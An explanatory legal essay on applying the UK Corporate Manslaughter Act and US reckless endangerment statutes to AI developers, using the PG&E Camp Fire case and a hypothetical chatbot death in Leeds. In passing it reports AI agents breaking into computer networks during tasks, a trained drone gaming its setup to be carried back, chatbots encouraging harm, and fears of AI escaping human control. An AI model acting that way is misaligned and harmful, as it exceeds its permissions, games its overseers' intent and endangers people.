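# Reckless Endangerment and Corporate Manslaughter Law as Models for AI Developer Liability

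## How the criminal law deals with dangerous companies

Corporate manslaughter is a crime that an organisation commits when grossly bad management causes a death. Reckless endangerment is knowingly exposing other people to a serious risk of death or injury, even if nobody gets hurt. The leading law on corporate manslaughter is the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, and many US states have reckless endangerment statutes. Legislators wrote these laws with older dangers in mind, such as building sites, railways, guns and cars. The question here is how well they would work against an AI developer, meaning a company that trains an AI system and decides how to test, release and safeguard it.

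In a civil case, the injured person sues for damages and has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be right. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction brings punishment and a public finding of wrongdoing.

### Harm and risk

Suppose a man fires a gun down a residential street at night. If the bullet kills a neighbour, a prosecutor can charge him with a homicide offence such as manslaughter. Homicide is a result crime, which means the prosecutor must prove that a specified harm occurred, here a death, and that the man's shot caused it.

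If a man's bullet lodges in a garden wall instead of killing someone, there is no homicide, although his act and state of mind are the same. An endangerment offence covers this case. It is complete once he puts people at risk, so the prosecutor must prove the danger but not any harm. The state can therefore act before anyone dies, but the court has to judge how big the risk was without a death as evidence. This is easy with bullets, whose effects everyone knows, but much harder with a new technology.

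### The ladder of fault

Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. The law recognizes several levels of fault, and the lower the level, the less the prosecutor has to prove about what the defendant was thinking.

| Level of fault | What the prosecutor must prove | The man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | He meant to bring about the harm | He aimed at the neighbour in order to kill |
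| Recklessness | He knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway | He knew people might be in the street and fired all the same |
| Gross negligence | His carelessness fell so far below a reasonable standard that it deserves criminal punishment, even if he was unaware of the risk | He never thought about passers-by, though any sensible person would have |
| Strict liability | He did the forbidden act, whatever he thought or knew | He broke a by-law that fines anyone who fires a gun in the town |

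According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, most ordinary US criminal statutes require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal, a standard just below intention. Deliberately avoiding those facts can count as knowing them. Companies that make dangerous products seldom want to hurt anyone, so the dispute is usually over whether they were reckless or grossly negligent.

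Two American cases in the same guide show how much awareness recklessness requires. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had warned Knoller about them repeatedly, and in about 30 incidents the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or run out of control. Knoller admitted to being too weak to hold them. After the dogs killed a neighbour, a jury convicted Knoller of murder as well as manslaughter. The California Supreme Court later held that this kind of murder requires defendants to be aware that their conduct endangers another person's life. In the other case, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. Juries give no reasons, so the verdict settles little about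 the law, but it suggests that a company's decision about cost and safety is hard to use as proof of conscious disregard.

Courts judge gross negligence by comparing the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person or company would have done, so prosecutors do not have to prove a guilty state of mind. This comparison presupposes that the industry has standards against which a court can measure the lapse.

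Legislatures mostly reserve strict liability for regulatory offences, such as selling contaminated food. In the United States, it can also apply to individual managers. Under the "responsible corporate official" doctrine, which two Supreme Court cases on food and drug law made prominent, prosecutors need only show that an official had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 survey of federal law, describes this as the least common way for officials to become liable for other people's crimes. The doctrine requires a statute that regulates something dangerous and does not specify the state of mind needed for a conviction.

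### Whose crime is the company's?

A company can act and know of risks only through people. To convict a company of most crimes, a court therefore needs an attribution rule, which determines whose acts and state of mind count as the company's own.

English courts long relied on the "directing mind" rule, also known as the identification principle. Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime that requires a mental state only if someone who represents its "controlling mind and will" committed it. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, explains in *Corporate criminal liability* that in practice this means a small number of directors and senior managers. The law firm Bracewell (2025) traces the rule to a 1915 shipping case. In Tesco v Nattrass, reported in 1972, the House of Lords held that the manager of a single supermarket did not count as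 Tesco. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2023), describes a 2018 case in which the court held that, on the facts, even Barclays' chief executive and chief finance officer were not its directing mind. The test was whether the company had given a person full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand. A company was therefore harder to convict the larger it was and the more its board delegated day-to-day work while keeping the final say.

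Parliament has now bypassed this rule through section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. The section makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. This wording closely follows the definition of senior management in the 2007 Act. Section 250 also repeals a 2023 version that applied only to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. An offence by the head of a division can now make the organisation guilty, and at an AI developer that could well include whoever runs research or product releases.

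The new rule is strict in some respects. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that good procedures are no defence and that the crime need not have been for the company's benefit. A company could in theory be guilty of a fraud against itself. It is unclear how prosecutors will use the power. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) noted in July 2026 that they had yet to bring a case even under the 2023 version. The rule covers foreign companies unless all the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence had the conduct been its own. That exception could be important if managers in California make every decision about a system that people use in Britain.

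It is also unclear whether section 250 creates a second way to convict companies for deaths. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) argues that a company is now guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if one of its senior managers is. However, section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished that offence for companies when the Act replaced it with corporate manslaughter, and a court would have to decide whether section 250 revives it. Either way, section 250 applies only if an individual manager committed the whole crime, including its mental element, so it does not cover a company where one manager knew of the danger and another made the decision.

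In the United States the federal rule is broader. The Supreme Court held in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) that Congress can treat the crimes of a company's agents as the company's own. A company can be liable for the crime of an employee at any level who acted within the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company had expressly forbidden the act. The Congressional Research Service observes that it is less certain whether prosecutors can add up what several employees separately knew. Many state criminal codes are narrower and may require misconduct by senior managers. Since state law governs most homicide and endangerment cases, the federal rule may be less useful against a dangerous AI developer than its breadth suggests.

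The law can instead judge the organisation itself. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, contrasts the two approaches. One treats certain decision-makers as the company's alter ego, and the other blames the company for organising itself badly. Austria uses both, making a company liable for its managers' crimes and for an employee's crime that management could have prevented, or made much harder, by taking proper care. The UK's 2007 Act largely takes the second approach, because liability depends on how senior management ran the company's activities. Failure-to-prevent offences also take the second approach, making a company guilty of not stopping a specified wrong unless it proves it had reasonable safeguards.

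### Pacific Gas and Electric and the Camp Fire

In November 2018 a worn hook failed on a transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility. The failure started the Camp Fire, which nearly destroyed the northern California town of Paradise. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire.

KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire* details the local district attorney's published summary of a grand jury's findings. In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the power line, warning that failure was "imminent". Officials set aside $200,000, but the company dropped the work in 2009 over the project manager's objections. In 2012 a tower on the line collapsed and dragged down four more. An engineer recommended inspecting the other towers, but nobody did. PG&E had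 also had a much more obvious warning in 2010, when one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. It was still on probation for the resulting federal convictions when the Camp Fire broke out.

Nobody at PG&E went to prison, because prosecutors considered charging individuals and decided they lacked the evidence. Bill Johnson, the chief executive who entered the company's 84 guilty pleas, had joined about six months after the fire. The warnings had reached different people over more than a decade, which is enough to make a company look culpable but may leave no single person whom a jury would convict. Because PG&E pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whose knowledge counted as the company's.

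The punishment was small. California law capped the fine at $10,000 for each manslaughter count, or $840,000 for all of them, and the fire charge added $50,000. State fees brought the total to the maximum of $3.48 million, or about $41,000 per death, according to KQED. PG&E also paid $500,000 towards the investigation, so press reports give the total as $4 million. The judge said an individual in a similar case would probably have received 90 years in prison, according to Fortune's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire* (2020).

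PG&E's bankruptcy plan set aside $13.5 billion for civil claims by victims of the Camp Fire and several other fires, almost 4,000 times the criminal fine. The company at first proposed to pay the fine out of that money, according to the University of San Diego (2020). Half of the $13.5 billion was to be paid in PG&E shares, so a much larger fine would have fallen partly on the victims. This illustrates an old objection to punishing companies, which is that fines fall on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong.

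The conviction produced a public admission of guilt, in a courtroom where the judge read out the name of each person who had died. It did not directly lead to closer supervision. PG&E's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, records that the plea agreement ruled out any sentence beyond the fine. An outside monitor did oversee PG&E, but as part of its probation for the pipeline explosion. That earlier case better shows what criminal law can add. A federal court can put a company on probation, order it to pay restitution, confiscate its property or bar it from certain kinds of business, and Slaughter and May note that exclusion from public contracts and damage to reputation may hurt more than the fine. Damages alone do not normally involve a court in the running of a company in this way. They also cannot send a manager to prison, though the PG&E prosecution did not do so either.

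### What AI adds

In the PG&E case, people were involved at every point where something went wrong. An AI system can itself do things that would be crimes if a person did them. A chatbot may tell a would-be poisoner how to proceed, or an AI agent may break into a computer network during a task its user thought harmless. But the system is not a legal person, and the law does not recognise it as having a state of mind. The directing mind rule, section 250 and the US federal rule all attribute a human being's offence to the company, so they do not apply if no human being has committed one.

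One response would be to make the AI system itself a defendant, much as the law did with companies. Weigend considers Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder's version of this idea the most sophisticated. They hold that guilt is something society attributes to an actor, and that people may one day expect of robots what they expect of each other. Weigend doubts that this helps at present. A company makes decisions through managers, who can respond to the threat of punishment, compensate victims and change how the company works. Today's machines cannot do any of this, and they could not understand reprogramming as punishment. Weigend does think the law could in principle hold companies responsible for harm done by robots that they control and benefit from.

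For now, prosecutors have to work back from the system to the people who built and released it. This is difficult because many people, often in different firms, contribute to a finished system, so it may be impossible to prove that any of them was at fault. A system that learns can also behave in ways none of them expected. Weigend cites a drone whose trainers wanted it to stay inside a circle. Whenever it strayed out, someone switched it off and carried it back in, and the drone learned to head for the edge so that it would be carried. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

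A developer is even better protected if a user commits a crime with the system's help. Helping with a crime is generally a crime only if the helper meant it to succeed, and according to Just Security, knowing about misuse and tolerating it is not normally enough. Just Security contrasts Backpage with FedEx. Backpage's managers coached advertisers of prostitution on getting round the website's rules, and they went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as any other parcel, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial.

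Just Security also suggests that unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability for what their systems do on their own. This argument seems weaker than it sounds, at least where recklessness is the test. Knoller could not have known which neighbour the dogs would attack, or when, and a developer that cannot predict any particular output may still know from its own tests that the system sometimes does something dangerous. Weigend goes further and allows that liability could be based on the act of giving the public a device whose behaviour nobody can predict, but is unsure whether that liability should be criminal.

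## The UK Corporate Manslaughter Act applied to an AI developer

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Prosecutors charged the owner, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter and lost. Under the directing mind rule, they could not combine the failings of several people to make a case against the company. *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (Roper, 2022) reports that 30 companies were charged with manslaughter under the old law and only eight, all small, were convicted.

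Parliament passed the 2007 Act to solve this problem. Under section 1, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a person's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to that person. The way senior management manages or organises those activities must be a substantial element of the breach.

In a hypothetical case, a Californian company's safety team warns managers in writing that a chatbot due for release sometimes gives dangerously wrong advice about drugs, but the company releases it on schedule. A few weeks later, a man in Leeds asks the chatbot whether he can safely take two drugs together. It tells him that he can, and he takes them and dies.

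### The company and its duty of care

The Act applies to corporations wherever they are incorporated, so it covers the developer. If one company in a group trained the model and another supplied the chatbot, prosecutors would still have to decide which to charge. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on corporate manslaughter allows them to charge more than one, provided that each company's own gross failings contributed to the death.

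The Act relies on existing duties of care in the civil law of negligence, including duties that arise from supplying goods or services, whether or not the customer pays. The judge decides whether a duty existed. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the best guide to whether an AI developer owes a duty is a non-binding statement on civil liability published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos.

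A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many uses that it may be hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. However, the Leeds developer offered the chatbot directly to the public, and its safety team had foreseen this use, so a court would probably find that the developer owed the man a duty. The answer would be less clear if another firm had built a health app on the model without telling the developer much about it.

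Terms of service stating that the chatbot does not give medical advice would not by themselves rule out liability. In 2024 a jury convicted Hongchi Xiao, who ran a "slapping and stretching" workshop, of gross negligence manslaughter after a diabetic participant who had signed a waiver stopped taking insulin and died. The trial judge told jurors that the waiver could not absolve Xiao of criminal liability but was relevant to whether she had relied on him for her safety, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026). A developer that marketed its chatbot as a source of health advice would find it hard to argue that nobody relied on it. The man's own carelessness would not prevent a prosecution either, even if the drugs were illegal.

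A duty to a stranger whom a user attacked with the chatbot's help would be much harder to establish. English law seldom holds one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but it can if the first person created a source of danger. The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that this exception could cover a developer that released its system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the system could do if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares developers with manufacturers of knives.

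A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a knife maker, because misuse of an AI model could do far more harm. Another difference is that a knife maker cannot see what its customers are doing, whereas a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers often can. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce accepts that liability is possible where a company had the power to prevent misuse and should have used it. A developer that had flagged the attacker's conversations and left the account open would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that knew nothing.

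### When is a breach gross?

A breach is gross under section 1(4)(b) if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". Judges often add phrases from older cases, such as "truly, exceptionally bad". Section 8 tells jurors what to look at:

- They must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety legislation, how serious this was and how much of a risk of death it posed.
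- They may consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged or tolerated the failure.
- They may consider official health and safety guidance.
- They may consider anything else they find relevant. The prosecutors' guidance mentions near misses, cost cutting and breaches of the organisation's own written procedures.

Prosecutors do not need evidence that senior managers were reckless, though it would help. According to the Act's Explanatory Notes, a company is not liable if someone dies despite its reasonable safeguards.

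The safety team's warnings would therefore not be enough by themselves. A safety team's job is to raise concerns, and a company that investigated them, added a filter and concluded that the remaining risk was small might have acted reasonably. The case against the Leeds developer would be stronger if it had ignored the warnings to save money or beat a competitor to market, or if earlier users had been hospitalised after receiving similar advice.

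The jury would also need a standard for judging the developer's conduct. In a building-site case, experts can point to detailed regulations and established practice. Britain has no comparable rules for chatbots, and in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker was still asking how the government would regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

One possible standard is the company's own safety framework. Several large developers publish these frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. A company that broke its framework would be breaching its own written procedures, and it could hardly argue that a standard it had chosen was unreasonable. But the framework would not bind the jury, and it is not "health and safety guidance" under section 8, a term that covers only publications by enforcement authorities. A company may also promise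 more than the law requires, and breaking such a promise is not necessarily negligent.

These frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and may barely cover bad advice on drugs. In the Leeds case, prosecutors would probably find the company's release checklist or its rules on how the chatbot should answer medical questions more useful.

Treating a framework as a legal standard gives companies a reason to keep it vague. A&O Shearman identifies a similar problem in the taskforce's view that application developers who issue safety updates are more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This view could discourage updates, but the firm expects the fear of liability for failing to fix a known problem to outweigh that effect. That seems right for updates but less so for frameworks, because a company can publish a framework that looks responsible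 but commits it to very little.

The developer might also argue that its competitors released chatbots with the same flaw. In civil cases, following common practice is good evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), a medical negligence case, the House of Lords held that courts may reject an accepted professional practice if it has no logical basis.

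Common practice would probably be a better defence to corporate manslaughter, since it is hard to fall "far below" reasonable expectations by doing what the rest of the industry does. Many of the expert witnesses would also come from that industry. Prosecutors would have their best chance if competitors had been more careful. They could put the man's question to other chatbots from the same period, and if most of these refused to answer or warned of the danger, the jury could use them as a benchmark even without regulations.

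### Senior management

The Act does not apply if only junior staff failed. Senior management's contribution must be "substantial", which the prosecutors' guidance interprets as more than trivial but less than total. That contribution does not have to be a gross breach by itself. Prosecutors can also add together the failings of several managers, which section 250 does not allow.

If the head of product read the Leeds warnings and overruled the safety team, this element would probably be satisfied. If the warnings never got past a team leader, the defence would blame junior staff. Prosecutors could reply that senior managers had organised the company in a way that kept such warnings from reaching them. Prosecutors would need evidence that this happened regularly, because a one-off failure may not be enough.

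Academics and parliamentary committees feared that this test would favour large companies. Roper recounts that two committees gave the example of a fatal management failure at a factory. A company with only that factory would be liable, but a company with ten might escape prosecution. The people who run an AI company's main chatbot would almost certainly count as senior management, but those in charge of a minor AI feature at a very large technology company might not.

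### Causation and the user's choice

The breach must have made a more than minimal contribution to the death, but it need not be the only or main cause. If the alleged breach is a failure to act, prosecutors must prove that the victim would otherwise have survived, or at least would not have died at that time and in that way.

Causation could be difficult to prove with AI. Suppose the safety team had asked for a filter and the company had refused. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different guardrails. They could replay the man's conversation many times with the filter on, but a chatbot's answers vary, so the result would be a percentage. Even 90% might not be enough. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) discusses the case of Ceon Broughton, who failed to get medical help for his girlfriend after she took drugs he had supplied. The Court of Appeal quashed his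 conviction for gross negligence manslaughter in 2020, because evidence that treatment would have given her a 90% chance of survival did not prove that his failure was a significant cause of her death.

Prosecutors would do better to argue that the breach was the decision to release the chatbot at all. The defence could still say that the man would have found the same advice elsewhere.

The man's own decision to take the drugs is a more familiar problem. In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies. A free, deliberate and informed choice breaks the chain of causation between the supplier and the death.

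The closest precedent for the Leeds case is the Court of Appeal's *R. v Rebelo (Bernard)* (2021). Bernard Rebelo sold an industrial chemical called DNP online as a slimming aid. Eloise Parry, a 21-year-old student with bulimia, bought some, took eight capsules and died. Her doctor, social worker and friends had repeatedly warned her that it could kill her. Two days before her death she told a friend that "the psychological desperation to take the pills is so hard to fight". A jury convicted Rebelo of gross negligence manslaughter after a retrial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that her choice to take DNP was not free and informed, which the court held depended on her ability to assess the risk and understand how toxic the substance was.

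Under this test, the man in Leeds did not make an informed choice if he believed the chatbot's assurance that the combination was safe. The developer would have a much stronger defence if he had known that the drugs might kill him and had only asked about doses. Prosecutors would then need evidence that something such as addiction or mental illness had impaired his judgement.

It may not matter that the developer kept its safety team's warnings secret. In *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), the Court of Appeal quashed Field's murder conviction. Field had given Peter Farquhar whisky while secretly intending him to die, and Farquhar had probably died from the whisky combined with a sedative. The court held that Field's hidden intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky uninformed. This suggests that jurors in the Leeds case should ask what the man understood about the drugs,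 regardless of what he knew about the company. The law may change, because the court gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

The same rule would usually defeat a prosecution over a stranger's death, because an attacker's free, deliberate and informed decision also breaks the chain of causation. Prosecutors would probably need to show that the attacker could not make such a decision, for example because of severe illness.

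### Limits of the Act and the liability of individuals

Corporate manslaughter requires a death, so the developer would not be guilty if the man in Leeds survived with brain damage, however badly it had behaved. The fatal harm must also occur in the UK, apart from special rules for places such as British ships. The Act can therefore apply to a Californian developer over a death in Leeds, wherever its managers made their decisions, but it does not cover a death in Paris even if the developer is based in London.

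Individuals cannot commit corporate manslaughter, even as accomplices. Prosecutors can charge them with gross negligence manslaughter instead, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They must prove that the individual personally owed the victim a duty of care and breached it when there was a serious and obvious risk of death. In *Winterton v Regina* (2018), the Court of Appeal confirmed that courts must judge this risk at the time of the breach, without hindsight.

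Written warnings that people would die could help prove the risk against a head of product who had read them. It would be harder to show that this manager personally owed a duty to a user in Leeds. Rebelo ran his own business and filled the capsules at home. Gillian Leivers, who received a 13-year sentence after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, managed the site day to day. Managers at a large AI developer are much further from the people who use its products.

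### Convictions and fines

In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical became the first company convicted under the Act. A geologist had died when an unsupported pit collapsed on him, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, had previously warned the company about such pits. The company had eight employees and a sole director, who had been on site shortly before the collapse, so the court did not need to interpret the senior management test. It fined the company £385,000, and the company went into liquidation.

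Most later cases have also involved small firms. Roper counted 29 convictions across the UK by April 2021, and in 86% of them the company had a turnover of £10 million or less. Only one large company, CAV Aerospace, was convicted, with a turnover of £73 million. Prosecutors also charged 13 organisations without success, five of which were large or very large. Roper blames the low number of cases mainly on the complicated enforcement system, but also notes that large organisations can afford better lawyers. One NHS trust spent nearly £500,000 on a successful defence.

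The Crown Prosecution Service has since reported 32 convictions and 11 acquittals in England and Wales up to June 2024, in a reply published in *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024). Kingsley Napley describes at least three later convictions, of a nursery, a guttering firm and UK Athletics, which would bring the total to at least 35. Scotland has had no recorded prosecutions, according to trade union research cited by the safety charity RoSPA.

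The Sentencing Council's guideline gives a range for fines of £180,000 to £20 million. Even the top of that range is very little for a leading AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, it takes in £180,000 about every two minutes and £20 million in less than four hours.

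However, the Act sets no maximum fine, and courts can go above the range for very large organisations. Under a recent revision of the guideline, courts should consider doing so, whereas the previous version only said they may, according to the barristers' chambers 2BR. Case law suggests that companies with a turnover above £400 million will probably count as very large, according to Mondaq's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines evolution not revolution*. But courts normally consider only the finances of the company being sentenced, so a developer's British subsidiary might receive a much smaller fine than its parent would.

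The court can also order a company to publicise its conviction and to remedy the failings that led to the death. A remedial order could in theory require a developer to change how it handles safety warnings, but it would probably come too late to affect the chatbot. UK Athletics pleaded guilty at least eight years after the accident, and few AI models stay in use that long.

### English offences that do not require a death

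Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. In a 1993 case against the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough. The burden then falls on the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This would be hard for the Leeds developer if its safety team had proposed a cheap fix.

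Tingle, in *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant*, argues that health and safety offences are much easier to prove than corporate manslaughter and can cost a company just as much. Directors and managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. A jury in a corporate manslaughter trial must take into account any relevant breach of section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, because it is health and safety legislation.

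Section 3 is less certain to apply to advice from a chatbot. Its wording seems broad enough, but regulators and courts have mostly applied the section to physical dangers from workplaces, premises and equipment. A developer that ran its service entirely from California could also argue that it did not conduct its business in Great Britain.

The other possibility is public nuisance, under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. A person commits this offence by intentionally or recklessly causing serious harm, or a risk of serious harm, to the public or a section of the public. Serious harm includes death, injury, disease and damage to property. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the maximum sentence is ten years' imprisonment. A developer could be guilty through section 250 if a senior manager knew of the risk and released the chatbot anyway.

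The main difficulty is that the offence requires harm to "the public". In R v Rimmington (2005), which concerned the older common law version of the offence, the House of Lords held that sending racist material to many people separately was not a public nuisance, because it did not injure the community as a whole. A developer could argue that a chatbot likewise gives each user a separate answer. Prosecutors would respond that releasing the chatbot was a single act that endangered all its users at once. The courts have not settled this, because prosecutors have mainly used section 78 against disruptive protesters.

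## US reckless endangerment statutes applied to an AI developer

Many American states have a general offence of putting people in danger, so prosecutors there would not have to stretch a public nuisance law to cover a dangerous product. The usual model is section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The section makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly enacted the same words in *Recklessly endangering another person*.

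Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, given the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient knowingly takes a substantial risk but is not reckless, because a careful surgeon might do the same.

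New York divides reckless endangerment into two degrees. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* defines the second-degree offence as recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person. It is a class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to 364 days in jail. The first-degree offence requires a "grave risk of death" and "a depraved indifference to human life", according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*. It is a class D felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

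A convicted company can be fined but not imprisoned. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 80.10* generally caps corporate fines at $40,000 for a class A misdemeanour and $80,000 for a felony, but a court can instead impose up to three times what the company gained from the crime. Under that alternative, an AI developer that skipped safety tests to release a profitable model early could face a large fine, but prosecutors would have to work out how much of the revenue came from skipping the tests.

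The offence varies from state to state. The Maine Legislature's *Reckless conduct* requires a substantial risk of serious bodily injury, and WomensLaw's *Reckless endangering in the second degree* shows that Hawaii's version mentions firing a gun in a populated area. Arizona requires a substantial risk of "imminent" death or injury, which would rule out many feared long-term dangers from AI. Neither California, where several leading AI companies are based, nor federal law has a general offence of this kind, although Congress has made it a crime to knowingly endanger people through hazardous waste or water pollution. A New York prosecutor could try to charge a Californian developer for endangering New Yorkers, but would first have to show that New York had jurisdiction over decisions made elsewhere.

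Companies can be convicted of reckless endangerment. Kessler Thermometer, a Long Island manufacturer, pleaded guilty to the first-degree offence in 2024. According to LI Life & Politics' *Company Owner Pleads Guilty to Felony Reckless Endangerment*, a physician had told its owner, Robert Peyser, in July 2020 that an employee had been exposed to toxic levels of mercury, but the company did not improve its safety procedures. Mercury spilled at the factory two years later, and doctors diagnosed four workers with poisoning. Insurance Journal's *Thermometer Factory Owner Gets Probation for Exposing Workers to Mercury* (2024) reports that the company had to pay $75,000 in fines and that Peyser received three years' probation.

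### Punishing the danger before the disaster

Prosecutors acted against Kessler only after workers fell ill, but the law did not require them to wait. Endangerment offences appeal to people who worry about catastrophic AI accidents mainly because prosecutors can act before the harm occurs. A large enough disaster could bankrupt the company that caused it, and the worst disasters could leave no court to hold a trial.

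Civil law has the same problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, points out that victims could not recover most of their losses from a bankrupt developer. He proposes awarding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. A court would still have to wait for that smaller harm, whereas an endangerment prosecution could begin before any harm occurred.

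David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks, has asked whether building an AI system that might kill everyone is already illegal. Krueger, who is not a lawyer, thinks the answer is "yes and no". Firing a gun towards places where people might be is reckless endangerment. Krueger thinks shoddy work on something safety-critical, such as building a bridge with substandard materials, is too, and he considers this a good description of how AI companies work. Prosecutors could also compare a powerful AI system to a dangerous pet whose owner fails to restrain it, and cite murders and suicides that chatbots have encouraged.

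Krueger also suggests that courts might refuse because American law tends not to punish conduct on speculation that it might kill people, and instead targets conduct that is roughly the same as what has killed before. Fleeing the police by car with an unwilling passenger endangers that passenger, and a court would presumably say the same about fleeing by van or boat. It is much less clear what would count as "roughly the same" as an AI system escaping human control. Krueger thinks a prosecution would be highly unusual but winnable if people widely understood and acknowledged the risks.

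The statutes do not require that somebody has already died in a similar way. An engineer can show a jury that a bridge of a completely new design is dangerous by calculating the load it will bear. The main difficulty is that nobody can do this calculation for human extinction. If the prosecution's expert puts the risk at 10% and an equally qualified defence expert puts it near zero, jurors will struggle to find a substantial risk beyond reasonable doubt. The developer could also argue that a criminal law must give fair warning of what it forbids, and that no statute made clear that training a model was a crime.

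A case about one system with a known defect would avoid much of this. In the Leeds example, a toxicologist could explain why the drugs are dangerous as easily as an engineer could explain why a bridge is unsafe.

### Danger to people

The general offence covers risks of death or physical injury to people. An intrusion into a computer network, like those by AI agents in July 2026, would count only if it also put people at risk, for example by disabling hospital equipment. New York has a separate offence for endangering other people's property (Public.Law, *Reckless endangerment of property*), but it is minor and does not reflect what is wrong with risking lives.

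The danger must also be real. In Commonwealth v. Trowbridge (1978), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment. A developer could argue that a model sitting on its own servers during training is like the unloaded gun, because it cannot yet hurt anyone. This argument weakens once employees give the model internet access, and weakens further once the public can use it. It would be strongest against a prosecution over the risk of extinction, since many people who fear that outcome expect it from future systems rather than current ones.

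### What makes a risk substantial?

The best-known answer comes from *People v. Hall* (2000), a Colorado Supreme Court case about a skiing accident. In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, was skiing fast and out of control down Vail mountain when he hit and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. An investigator with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. A lower court dismissed a charge of reckless manslaughter because death was not "at least more likely than not". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a risk can be substantial even if the harm will probably not happen, and that courts must weigh the likelihood of the harm against how bad it would be.

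This approach helps a prosecutor with a danger that is unlikely but severe. It does not say what to do about the number of people at risk. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000. The expected number of deaths is the same:

- 1/10 × 1 = 0.1
- 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1

If a court multiplied likelihood by harm, it would have to treat the two releases alike, even though the first is 1,000 times more likely to kill at least one person. New York's statute concerns the risk to "another person", and in the second case each of the 1,000 people faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000. Many jurors would call the first risk substantial and the second remote. Hall does not settle the matter, because the harm at issue there was one person's death.

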